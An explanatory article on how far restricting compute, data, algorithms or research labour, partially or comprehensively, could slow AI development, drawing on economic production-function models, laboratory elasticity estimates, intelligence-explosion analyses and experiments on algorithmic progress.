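# Partial and comprehensive restrictions on the inputs to AI progress: how much each can slow development

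## The inputs to AI progress and the ways of restricting them

Developers make modern AI systems by training them. A program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, processes text, images or other data, and the training procedure changes those values step by step until the program performs well. The result is called a model. Its abilities depend on the amount of computing power used to train it, the data, and the training methods. The research that produces those methods also requires computing power and skilled labour.

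Governments, companies and campaigners have proposed slowing AI by limiting one or more of these inputs. A partial restriction limits some inputs and lets the others grow, while a comprehensive restriction limits all the main inputs at once and includes checks that everyone complies. Researchers disagree about whether a partial restriction would stop progress or only slow it, how large any slowdown would be, and what would happen once the restriction ended.

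### Compute, data, methods and labour

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest input to count. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. Training compute is the number of these operations used to train a model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a proposal for tracking how far AI automates AI research, lists AI companies' uses of compute as pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model acquires its general abilities), mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, inference inside the company and deployment to customers. Inference compute runs a model after training. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, including the many that fail.

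*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments used the other 90%. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. These estimates come from outside analysts, and it is unclear what the experimental share consists of. If they are roughly right, a ban on large final runs would not restrict most research compute, except for experiments big enough to fall under the ban.

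Data are the text, code, images and recorded tasks from which a model learns. For language models, training compute is approximately 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of words or word fragments in the training data. Ho and colleagues (2024) use this rule in their estimates in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. To use more compute, a developer therefore has to build a larger model, find more data, or do both. Cunningham and colleagues list high-quality data among the possible bottlenecks, meaning inputs so scarce and so hard to replace that adding others barely helps. As a counterpoint, they cite Ho and colleagues' argument that most better methods work by getting more out of the same data.

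The methods include the design of the model, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and the later stages of training that turn a general model into a useful one. Improvement in these methods is called algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes it as either reaching the same capability with less training compute or reaching greater capability with the same amount. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, a little under a threefold gain in efficiency each year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a halving time of nine months for image classification. Better algorithms can also make a finished model cheaper to run.

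These improvements come from research labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. AI systems now do part of this work, and the supply of AI labour depends on inference compute. A company with more inference compute can run more copies of a model, run fewer but smarter models, or let each one reason for longer (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025). A limit on chips therefore also limits the supply of AI labour, though not of human labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much inference compute the companies use for research.

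In their model, the inputs combine in two stages. First, human labour, AI capabilities, experiment compute and inference compute produce better algorithms. Those algorithms, training compute and data then produce more capable AI, which helps find further improvements. A cap on training compute affects the next model, whereas a cap on experiment compute takes longer to have an effect because it acts mainly on the methods behind later models.

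### Effective compute

A single product ties methods and training compute together:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) compares the compute needed to train a model with 2018 methods to the compute needed to reach the same capability by scaling up 2012 methods. On that basis, the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments rose 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) writes effective compute as A × C, algorithmic efficiency times compute, and assumes that a model's capability depends only on this product.

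If governments froze training compute at its present level but algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, effective compute, which is the product of the two, would still rise ninefold in two years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the same calculation in terms of hardware. At this rate, a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors who monitored only the largest clusters would therefore soon need to monitor smaller ones too.

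Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3 times a year in the total number of AI chips. If training compute grew at that rate and efficiency tripled each year, effective compute would rise nearly a hundredfold in two years. With training compute frozen, the same rise would take a little over four years. On these figures, a freeze would roughly halve the speed of progress.

The figures could be wrong in either direction. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from about 3 times for pre-training alone to 10 times for the whole process of making a model, and at 10 times, a frozen budget would still yield a hundredfold rise in two years. But the figures could also overstate progress, because efficiency might not keep rising at the old rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found evidence that some improvements deliver their full benefit only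 at large scale, so that further gains need ever more compute. If so, freezing compute would also slow the growth in efficiency.

### How the question arose

The public argument began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in March 2023 and that drew more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They wrote that they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general. Research on methods, the building of data centres and the use of existing models could continue.

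Later that year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed what he called a "partial pause". He preferred a global pause on scaling, on the hardware for it and on algorithmic work that would advance it. But he feared that campaigning for this would instead produce something narrower, such as rules in only some countries, or a temporary ban on large training runs with no limits on hardware or algorithms. When such a ban ended, he thought, progress might be far faster than if nobody had paused. He still thought an American moratorium on runs above a compute threshold, with broad public support, would probably be good even without controls on hardware and algorithms, largely because of the signal it would send to other countries. He thought it would be bad to have a pause by executive order that was spottily enforced and likely to end under the next government.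 He held both views with little confidence, and he disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president.

In a debate about pausing AI, people who all thought AI dangerous agreed little on what "pause" meant. *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, sorts their positions into a simple pause of some months, a "surgical" pause timed for just before AI becomes dangerous, a pause until regulators are ready, a total stop, and no pause. Nobody in the debate defended a simple six-month pause.

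The question came back in 2026, when legislators proposed bills against new data centres and OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily delayed training. Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thought current models were strong enough for this, and that even "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk.

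### Four ways of being partial

A restriction may cover some inputs and not others. The 2023 letter concerned only training runs. Anthropic's delay in late 2026 was similarly partial. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Smaller-scale research continued and was expected to recover some of the lost time, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

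A restriction may apply only above a certain scale. The usual reason, given in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), is that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for the power of the resulting model. A threshold in operations is easy to write into law, and it spares universities and small firms. But a fixed threshold becomes less restrictive as methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, a run just below the line will after two years produce what once took nine times the permitted compute. Amodei would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains. Better methods would not weaken such a threshold, but someone would have to measure capability reliably, and he has not proposed any values.

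A restriction may also bind only some actors. The institute could describe its request as addressed to "a very small pool of actors" because few companies could train such models in 2023. A rule for one company or country can halt work there while rivals continue to develop more advanced models. Some participants in the 2023 debate expected researchers to move, in person or remotely, to laboratories outside the paused countries. A restriction may therefore succeed in slowing the party it binds but fail to slow AI progress worldwide, so the two effects need to be measured separately.

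Finally, a restriction may be temporary. Alexander reported the common objection that the letter's six-month pause might not stop anything, because companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next large run anyway. A time limit can also create an overhang, a stock of unused inputs that builds up during the restriction and allows a jump in progress when it ends.

Most actual measures are partial in several of these ways. Anthropic, for example, has adopted a 14-day wait between training each model that advances the frontier and using it to help improve its successors. This temporarily restricts one input, AI research labour, and applies only to the newest models at one firm.

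### Slowing, halting, and the amount already in use

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks for a slower pace of AI development but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable." Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, considers slowing insufficient and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI. A measure that delays some capability by two years would meet Amodei's goal but not Casar's.

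Restrictions also differ in whether they slow an input's growth, stop it, or cut the amount already in use. The 2023 letter quoted an OpenAI statement that advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth rate of compute for new models, which would have let training runs keep growing, but more slowly. A ban on new data centres stops the growth of hardware at those sites, but existing chips keep running, and their owners can switch them to other uses. A company that divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024 could in principle make its final training runs ten times larger without buying a chip, if it gave up all its experiments.

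Whitfill and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation that shows why the difference matters:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is experiment compute, and β and λ are positive constants. The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves. β measures how much harder ideas get to find as methods improve, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate. If E stops growing, efficiency still rises, but by a smaller percentage each year. Halving E immediately divides the speed of improvement by 2^λ, and improvement stops only if all experiment compute is removed.

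With both constants set to 1 for easy arithmetic, efficiency that had been tripling each year would grow by a factor of about 3.2 in the two years after a freeze on experiment compute, compared with 9 under the simple product in the earlier example. This result depends on the assumption that experiment compute is the only input that holds research back, which Whitfill and colleagues themselves call contestable. That assumption rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve algorithms at an accelerating pace on fixed hardware.

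### Two opposed intuitions

One intuition is that removing one necessary input stops all progress. Training a model requires chips, and so does developing new methods, because researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) infers that restricting compute may slow algorithmic progress too. On this view, regulators can hold back the whole process by restricting only the input that is easiest to count and guard.

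The opposite intuition is that AI progress will continue despite a limit on any single input. The same paper gives a reason for this view. If dangerous capabilities come to need less and less compute, governments may be unable to monitor all the compute that matters. Alexander gives the example of a ban on every computer larger than a laptop. Nobody could train a good model on a laptop in 2023, but laptops and training methods improve each year, so at some point, perhaps decades away, the ban would no longer prevent anything. Companies would also look for loopholes, such as building models with fewer parameters than the rule allows and using them more efficiently.

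Most of the measures under discussion would make compute, data or labour scarcer, or stop them growing, rather than remove them entirely. Their effect depends largely on how easily developers can replace the scarce input with more of the others, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. A cap on compute would cause little delay if better methods and more research labour can make up for the missing chips. But if those methods come only from large experiments, the cap would slow growth in both physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, the two factors of effective compute.

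## Economic theory: when one scarce input holds back the others

Economists use production functions to work out what happens when one input becomes scarce. A production function is a formula for calculating the quantity of output from the quantities of inputs. For AI research, the main inputs are labour and computing power for experiments, and the output is research effort.

### A formula for research effort

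The standard formula for this problem is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI companies:

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is experiment compute and L is labour, whether human or AI. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution is σ. The exponent ρ depends on σ, and is negative for complements (σ below 1) and positive for substitutes (σ above 1). At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). At σ = 0 research effort equals the smaller of the two inputs, so adding to the larger one does not increase research effort.

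Suppose compute and labour carry equal weight and both start at 1, so that research effort is also 1. A regulator then cuts compute to a tenth and leaves labour alone. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1. Compute's term is 0.1^(−1), or 10, and labour's term is 1. Their average is 5.5, and raising that to the power −1 gives 0.18, so research effort falls to 18% of its old level. The table shows the same calculation for other elasticities, and for the case where compute is frozen while labour grows.

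| Elasticity of substitution | Compute cut to a tenth, labour unchanged | Compute frozen, labour up tenfold | Compute frozen, unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% of research effort remains | × 1 | × 1 |
| 0.5 | 18% | × 1.8 | × 2 |
| 1 | 32% | × 3.2 | no limit |
| 2 | 43% | × 4.3 | no limit |

When inputs are complements, restricting one is enough to hold back research effort. At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of extra labour would bring research effort back above 20% of its level before the cut. At an elasticity of 1, ten times as much labour would make up the loss. At an elasticity of 2, 2.8 times as much would be enough, which would take the leading companies at most about eighteen months at their recent rate of hiring. A government that wanted the cut's effect to last would then have to limit labour too. Cutting both inputs to a tenth would reduce research effort to 10% of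 its old level at any elasticity.

Whitfill and Wu relate research effort, F, to the speed of progress with a version of the earlier equation for algorithmic efficiency, A, in which research effort replaces experiment compute: dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ. θ is a constant, and φ equals the earlier 1 − β, so ideas get harder to find when φ is below 1. The exponent λ is at most 1, to allow for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ were 0.5, cutting research effort to 10% of its former level would slow progress only to 32% of its former speed.

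The CES formula is also unreliable at the extremes. At an elasticity of 2, it implies that a quarter of research effort would remain if every computer were removed, even though nobody can test a training method without one.

### Ceilings on speed when compute is frozen

For complements, the last column of the table is a ceiling on how fast research can go with a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that this ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. Economists have estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and the research institute Epoch AI used this figure to argue that a software-only intelligence explosion would end early. With equal weights, it implies that AI software could improve at most about six times as fast as today, even with unlimited AI researchers.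 The economic estimates that Forethought considers run from roughly 0.45 to 0.87, and across that range the ceiling rises from about 2 to about 100 times today's speed.

So even if compute and labour are complements, a freeze on hardware need not hold progress to its present pace. With a ceiling of six, a single year could bring six years' worth of software progress, at least until the growing difficulty of finding ideas slowed it. The ceiling is also sensitive to the weight given to compute. At the manufacturing elasticity, it is about 6 with a weight of 0.5, 2.4 with a weight of 0.7, and 20 with a weight of 0.3.

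Forethought gives several reasons to think that compute is less of a bottleneck in AI research than capital is in a factory. The manufacturing estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by many powers of ten. The estimates also mostly cover short periods, and over longer ones firms find new ways of working that suit whatever they have in abundance. They measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. Forethought also gives a toy example, which would be hopelessly impractical, in which an unlimited number of AI systems could in principle do an experiment's arithmetic by reasoning it through instead of running the experiment.

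A more practical objection is that better algorithms let researchers run more of the experiments they need on the same chips. Sceptics reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and that greater efficiency does not increase their number because the largest models become more efficient too. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, as the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against a very rigid bottleneck, but weaker evidence about a future in which labour grows a thousandfold and compute does not grow at all.

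Forethought estimates an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would hardly slow an acceleration in its early stages but could halt it later. The estimate rests partly on the author's sense, informed by talking to AI researchers, that a ceiling on AI progress below ten times today's speed is implausible. A reader who finds such a low ceiling plausible has little reason to accept the estimate.

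### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research directly, using 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company trying to keep its costs down buys more of whichever input becomes cheaper, and the size of the shift shows how easily the two inputs replace each other. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

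The baseline version measures compute in operations. The price of an operation fell sharply relative to wages, and the companies responded by increasing compute per employee more than proportionally. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

The alternative version allows for the possibility that useful experiments must grow along with the models. It replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

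E = x × research compute / training compute

The factor x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is informative enough, x is 1,000. With this change, the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

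The two versions give different results because they imply opposite price trends. Suppose the price of an operation halves while the largest training run becomes ten times bigger. Each operation is then cheaper, but an experiment at the scale of the largest run costs five times as much. In both versions, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, they were replacing labour with it, but if experiments were getting more expensive, they were paying more for something that labour could not replace.

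Under the alternative formula, the number of near-frontier experiments would rise if a cap on final training runs held down training compute while research compute kept growing. Companies could then study methods for models of the permitted size more thoroughly than before. To slow that research, a regulator would also have to limit experiment compute.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods:

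| Sample or method | Elasticity, compute counted in operations | Elasticity, compute counted in frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe these results as qualitatively similar. But with the different measure of compute prices, the baseline drops to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, and even a small move across 1 changes whether there is a ceiling.

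The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate, mentioned earlier, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute that year. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, because only changes over time matter. Drift in the true ratio would distort both estimates, especially the alternative version, because assuming a fixed ratio of research to training compute implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

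The headcounts and wages are also rough, because the headcounts include sales and operations staff and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The regression also has an endogeneity problem, meaning that an unmeasured cause may be driving both sides of the relationship. If researchers became more productive, for example, companies might both pay them more and give them more compute, which would look like substitution in the regression. To correct for this, the last row of the table uses wages in the surrounding area, which a single laboratory's productivity should barely affect.

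The baseline has somewhat better data behind it, but if it were the right description, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely. The study therefore gives no firm basis for treating compute as either replaceable or irreplaceable. The open question it identifies is whether experiments must keep growing with the largest models.

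### When a freeze on hardware would fail

The case that would defeat a freeze on hardware altogether is a software-only intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu suppose that a company has an AI system able to replace its human researchers. Labour then becomes

L = H + A × (inference compute) / c

where H is the number of human researchers and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher when the system first appears. As algorithmic efficiency A rises, the same chips run more AI researchers, who raise A further. Whether this loop accelerates without limit depends on the elasticity:

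- **With complements (σ below 1)**, it accelerates only if φ is greater than 1. Research effort cannot rise above its ceiling, so acceleration would require ideas to become easier to find as efficiency improves. In that case a fixed team of humans could have produced an explosion too, and Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible.
- **At an elasticity of exactly 1**, the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. Labour can grow without limit, but compute's share of the work stays fixed and dilutes the effect.
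- **With substitutes (σ above 1)**, the condition is φ + λ > 1, which is much easier to meet because labour alone can carry research forward.

For φ below 1, the last condition holds exactly when the returns to research effort, r = λ/(1 − φ), exceed 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

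Ho and Whitfill give these estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and warn that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise. The uncertainty ranges for some of the estimates extend below 1, where progress on fixed hardware would gradually fade. The estimates are also based on decades of growing compute, and a freeze would end that growth.

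Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, say the evidence on compute is mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to larger ones, and better extrapolation may be possible.

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, think it about 60% likely that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten. Forethought tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, after allowing for compute bottlenecks. These are personal probabilities that nobody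 can yet test. If they are even roughly right, governments cannot rely on a hardware freeze alone to prevent very rapid progress once AI can do the research.

### Other bottlenecks

Besides compute for experiments, Cunningham and colleagues consider whether human labour, inference compute or data could run short. If AI systems can do most research tasks but lack the judgement to choose good projects, people who have that judgement become the scarce input, and running more copies of the AI adds less and less.

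An early test suggests this can happen quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human researchers declined much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task.

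Uneven automation can also speed up progress briefly before it stalls. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute use to zero, total efficiency would at most double. Further progress would then depend on people improving the other process.

Data could hold back progress too, but more in some fields than others. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can instead generate their own attempts and learn from checking them. Getting new data in biology may require slow and expensive laboratory work. Forethought replies, much as Ho and colleagues do, that software progress reduces the need for data. But AI may not keep finding software improvements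 that reduce this need when new data run short.

Time is another constraint that money cannot easily remove. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. Repeatedly improving an existing model may avoid some of the wait, but the limits of this approach are unclear.

### Is the feedback loop already self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could now speed up by itself, with human labour, training compute and other outside inputs held constant. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and their condition for it is that three numbers multiplied together exceed 1:

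(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of AI capability) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They use a value of about 1 for the return to research, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, based on the historical relationship between training compute and index scores. The middle number then has to be above about 0.15, which means each one-point rise in the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would need to have that effect.

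The researchers estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that a newer model makes them about four times as productive, and spreading that gain over 16 points gives the 9% estimate. The researchers think the staff's figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain further below the threshold, so they judge that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

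These numbers give a product of about 0.6, so if compute and human labour were frozen today, algorithms would keep improving with help from AI, but at a declining rate. The calculation is rough, and its central quantity is changing because each new generation of models has been more useful for research than the last. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

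In their wider model, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and therefore for better AI. A hardware freeze would break this loop by stopping companies from turning revenue into chips, although they could still spend it on data and staff. Companies with growing supplies of compute have had good reason to develop methods that work best at large scale. A long freeze would give them more reason to look for methods that suit small training runs, as some academic laboratories already do. An estimate of substitutability based on the years when compute was growing could therefore understate how well companies would adapt to a permanent limit.

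### Capability and efficiency

The CES formula treats labour as a single quantity, so enough mediocre researchers can always replace an excellent one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops this assumption and divides AI's contribution into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. In the model, research tasks are complements, with an elasticity of 0.61 in the main calculation, and an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

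If AI becomes more efficient but can't do any new tasks, the tasks that still need people limit research output. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a fixed human workforce, AI that can do half of all research tasks could raise output at most fourfold, however efficient it became, and AI that can do nine-tenths of them could raise it at most a hundredfold. If AI can do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover a growing number of tasks, and progress slows as ideas become harder to find.

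Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return on research that must exceed 1. His estimate for efficiency is 1.07, which is the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research staff. His estimate for capability is 3.45, based on METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software, and estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. The uncertainty ranges are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

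When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. He concludes that policymakers who want to slow AI should target efficiency first, because in the model, lowering the efficiency return to 1 would rule out an explosion no matter how fast capability improved.

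This is an argument for a partial restriction, provided it falls on the right input. The efficiency return would have to fall by only about 6% at the central estimate, but by 60% at the top of the range. Efficiency gains are also harder to police than chips because they come from many separate improvements to code and methods. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out experiment compute. If experiments are the bottleneck, limiting them might prevent an explosion without controls on efficiency.

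### When AI supplies the labour

The theory's practical importance depends on how much of the research AI already does, and most of the figures on this come from the companies themselves. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's statement that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% in about half a year to August 2026. OpenAI says nearly every part of the company uses AI assistance, and Google says it also uses AI widely for coding, technical design and research ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

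These figures measure activity more than results, since a company can generate far more code without making discoveries any faster. Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic's 26%. Tadepalli explains that the company divided its model research into 378 types of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how automated each one was, but published only the totals. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well short of the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Chan and colleagues add that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

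If the trend continues, labour will stop being the scarce input. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's existing compute could run the equivalent of millions of them, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands. A freeze on new chips would not shrink this AI workforce, and better algorithms would enlarge it. Even a company that lost nine-tenths of its chips could run the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of researchers.

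A deep cut in compute would nevertheless reduce research effort more if AI replaced human researchers. In the worked example, cutting compute to a tenth left 43% of research effort at an elasticity of 2, because the human staff could carry on. If AI does all the research, the same cut removes nine-tenths of the labour as well as nine-tenths of the experiments, and research effort falls to 10% whatever the elasticity. A rule that applied only to experiments, or only to final training runs, would not have this effect, because companies could keep running their AI researchers on the remaining chips.

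## Training experiments: how far the gains from better algorithms depend on scale

Discovering a training method and benefiting from it can take very different amounts of compute. A cap on compute slows the search for new methods if discovery takes a lot, and developers under the cap gain little even from well-known methods if benefiting from them takes a lot. To measure the compute needed to benefit, researchers run training experiments in which they train models with an old method and a new one, then compare how much compute each takes to reach the same performance.

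If a model trained the old way with C operations performs as well as one trained the new way with C/f operations, the compute-equivalent gain is f. A scale-independent improvement has the same gain at every size of training run, while the gain from a scale-dependent improvement changes with size, usually growing as runs get larger. Estimates based on published models' results mostly assume scale independence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes this assumption in its main method and leaves the alternative to future work.

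### Removing one improvement at a time

Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper they have since revised. They began with ablations, in which researchers remove one component from a working system, or swap in an older version, to measure how much that component contributes. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a very small example of the design behind today's language models.

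Most components contributed little. A better way of normalising the numbers inside the network cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, a newer procedure for adjusting the parameters by 1.67, and a newer way of recording word order by 1.44. Different schedules for the size of each parameter adjustment changed the result by less than 5%.

The gains from separate improvements also overlapped. Before 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time, whereas a Transformer processes a whole passage at once. Replacing an LSTM with a modern Transformer that had all the later improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain at this scale, but multiplying the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold gain. The researchers suggest that an old part works poorly in a modern system, so removing improvements one at a time exaggerates the value of each.

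Including rough estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each word) brought the total gain to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

To look for it, Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. As compute C rises, a model's prediction error falls towards a floor set by the unpredictability of language itself:

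error above the floor = a × C^(−α)

The constant a sets the starting level, and the scaling exponent α describes how quickly extra compute reduces the error. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the Transformer's remaining error but only 14% of the LSTM's.

That small difference in exponents makes the Transformer's advantage grow with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy error target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the fitted lines to 2017 training budgets gives a gain of about 77-fold. The advantage grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), where C is the Transformer's compute, or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in C. An early-style Transformer without four of the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern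 one, which suggests that the gains from those improvements depend little on scale.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between parameters and data. Kaplan scaling, published in 2020, recommended using most of any extra compute for larger models. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that models and datasets should grow together. The two rules give similar results for small training runs but diverge for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this effect from published formulas, not from their own experiments.

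At a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their reconstruction combines three gains: 352-fold from the move from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and about 2.6-fold from everything else. Multiplied together, these come to roughly 3,360-fold. The first two gains, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms, the natural way to divide up gains that multiply. (By this measure, two gains of 10 would each contribute half of a total gain of 100.) The reconstructed total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate.

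Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then changed nothing except the size of their training runs, which grew each year. Their algorithms would have seemed to improve every year when compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, but a comparison with an earlier Transformer would have shown no improvement.

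### How secure the reconstruction is

The experiments were very small. The final runs took three days on eight V100s, an old Nvidia chip, and the 2023 figures depend on extending the fitted lines far beyond the scale of any model the researchers trained. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises the first version of the study for extrapolating over five orders of magnitude, since the way the gains depend on scale might itself change at larger scales.

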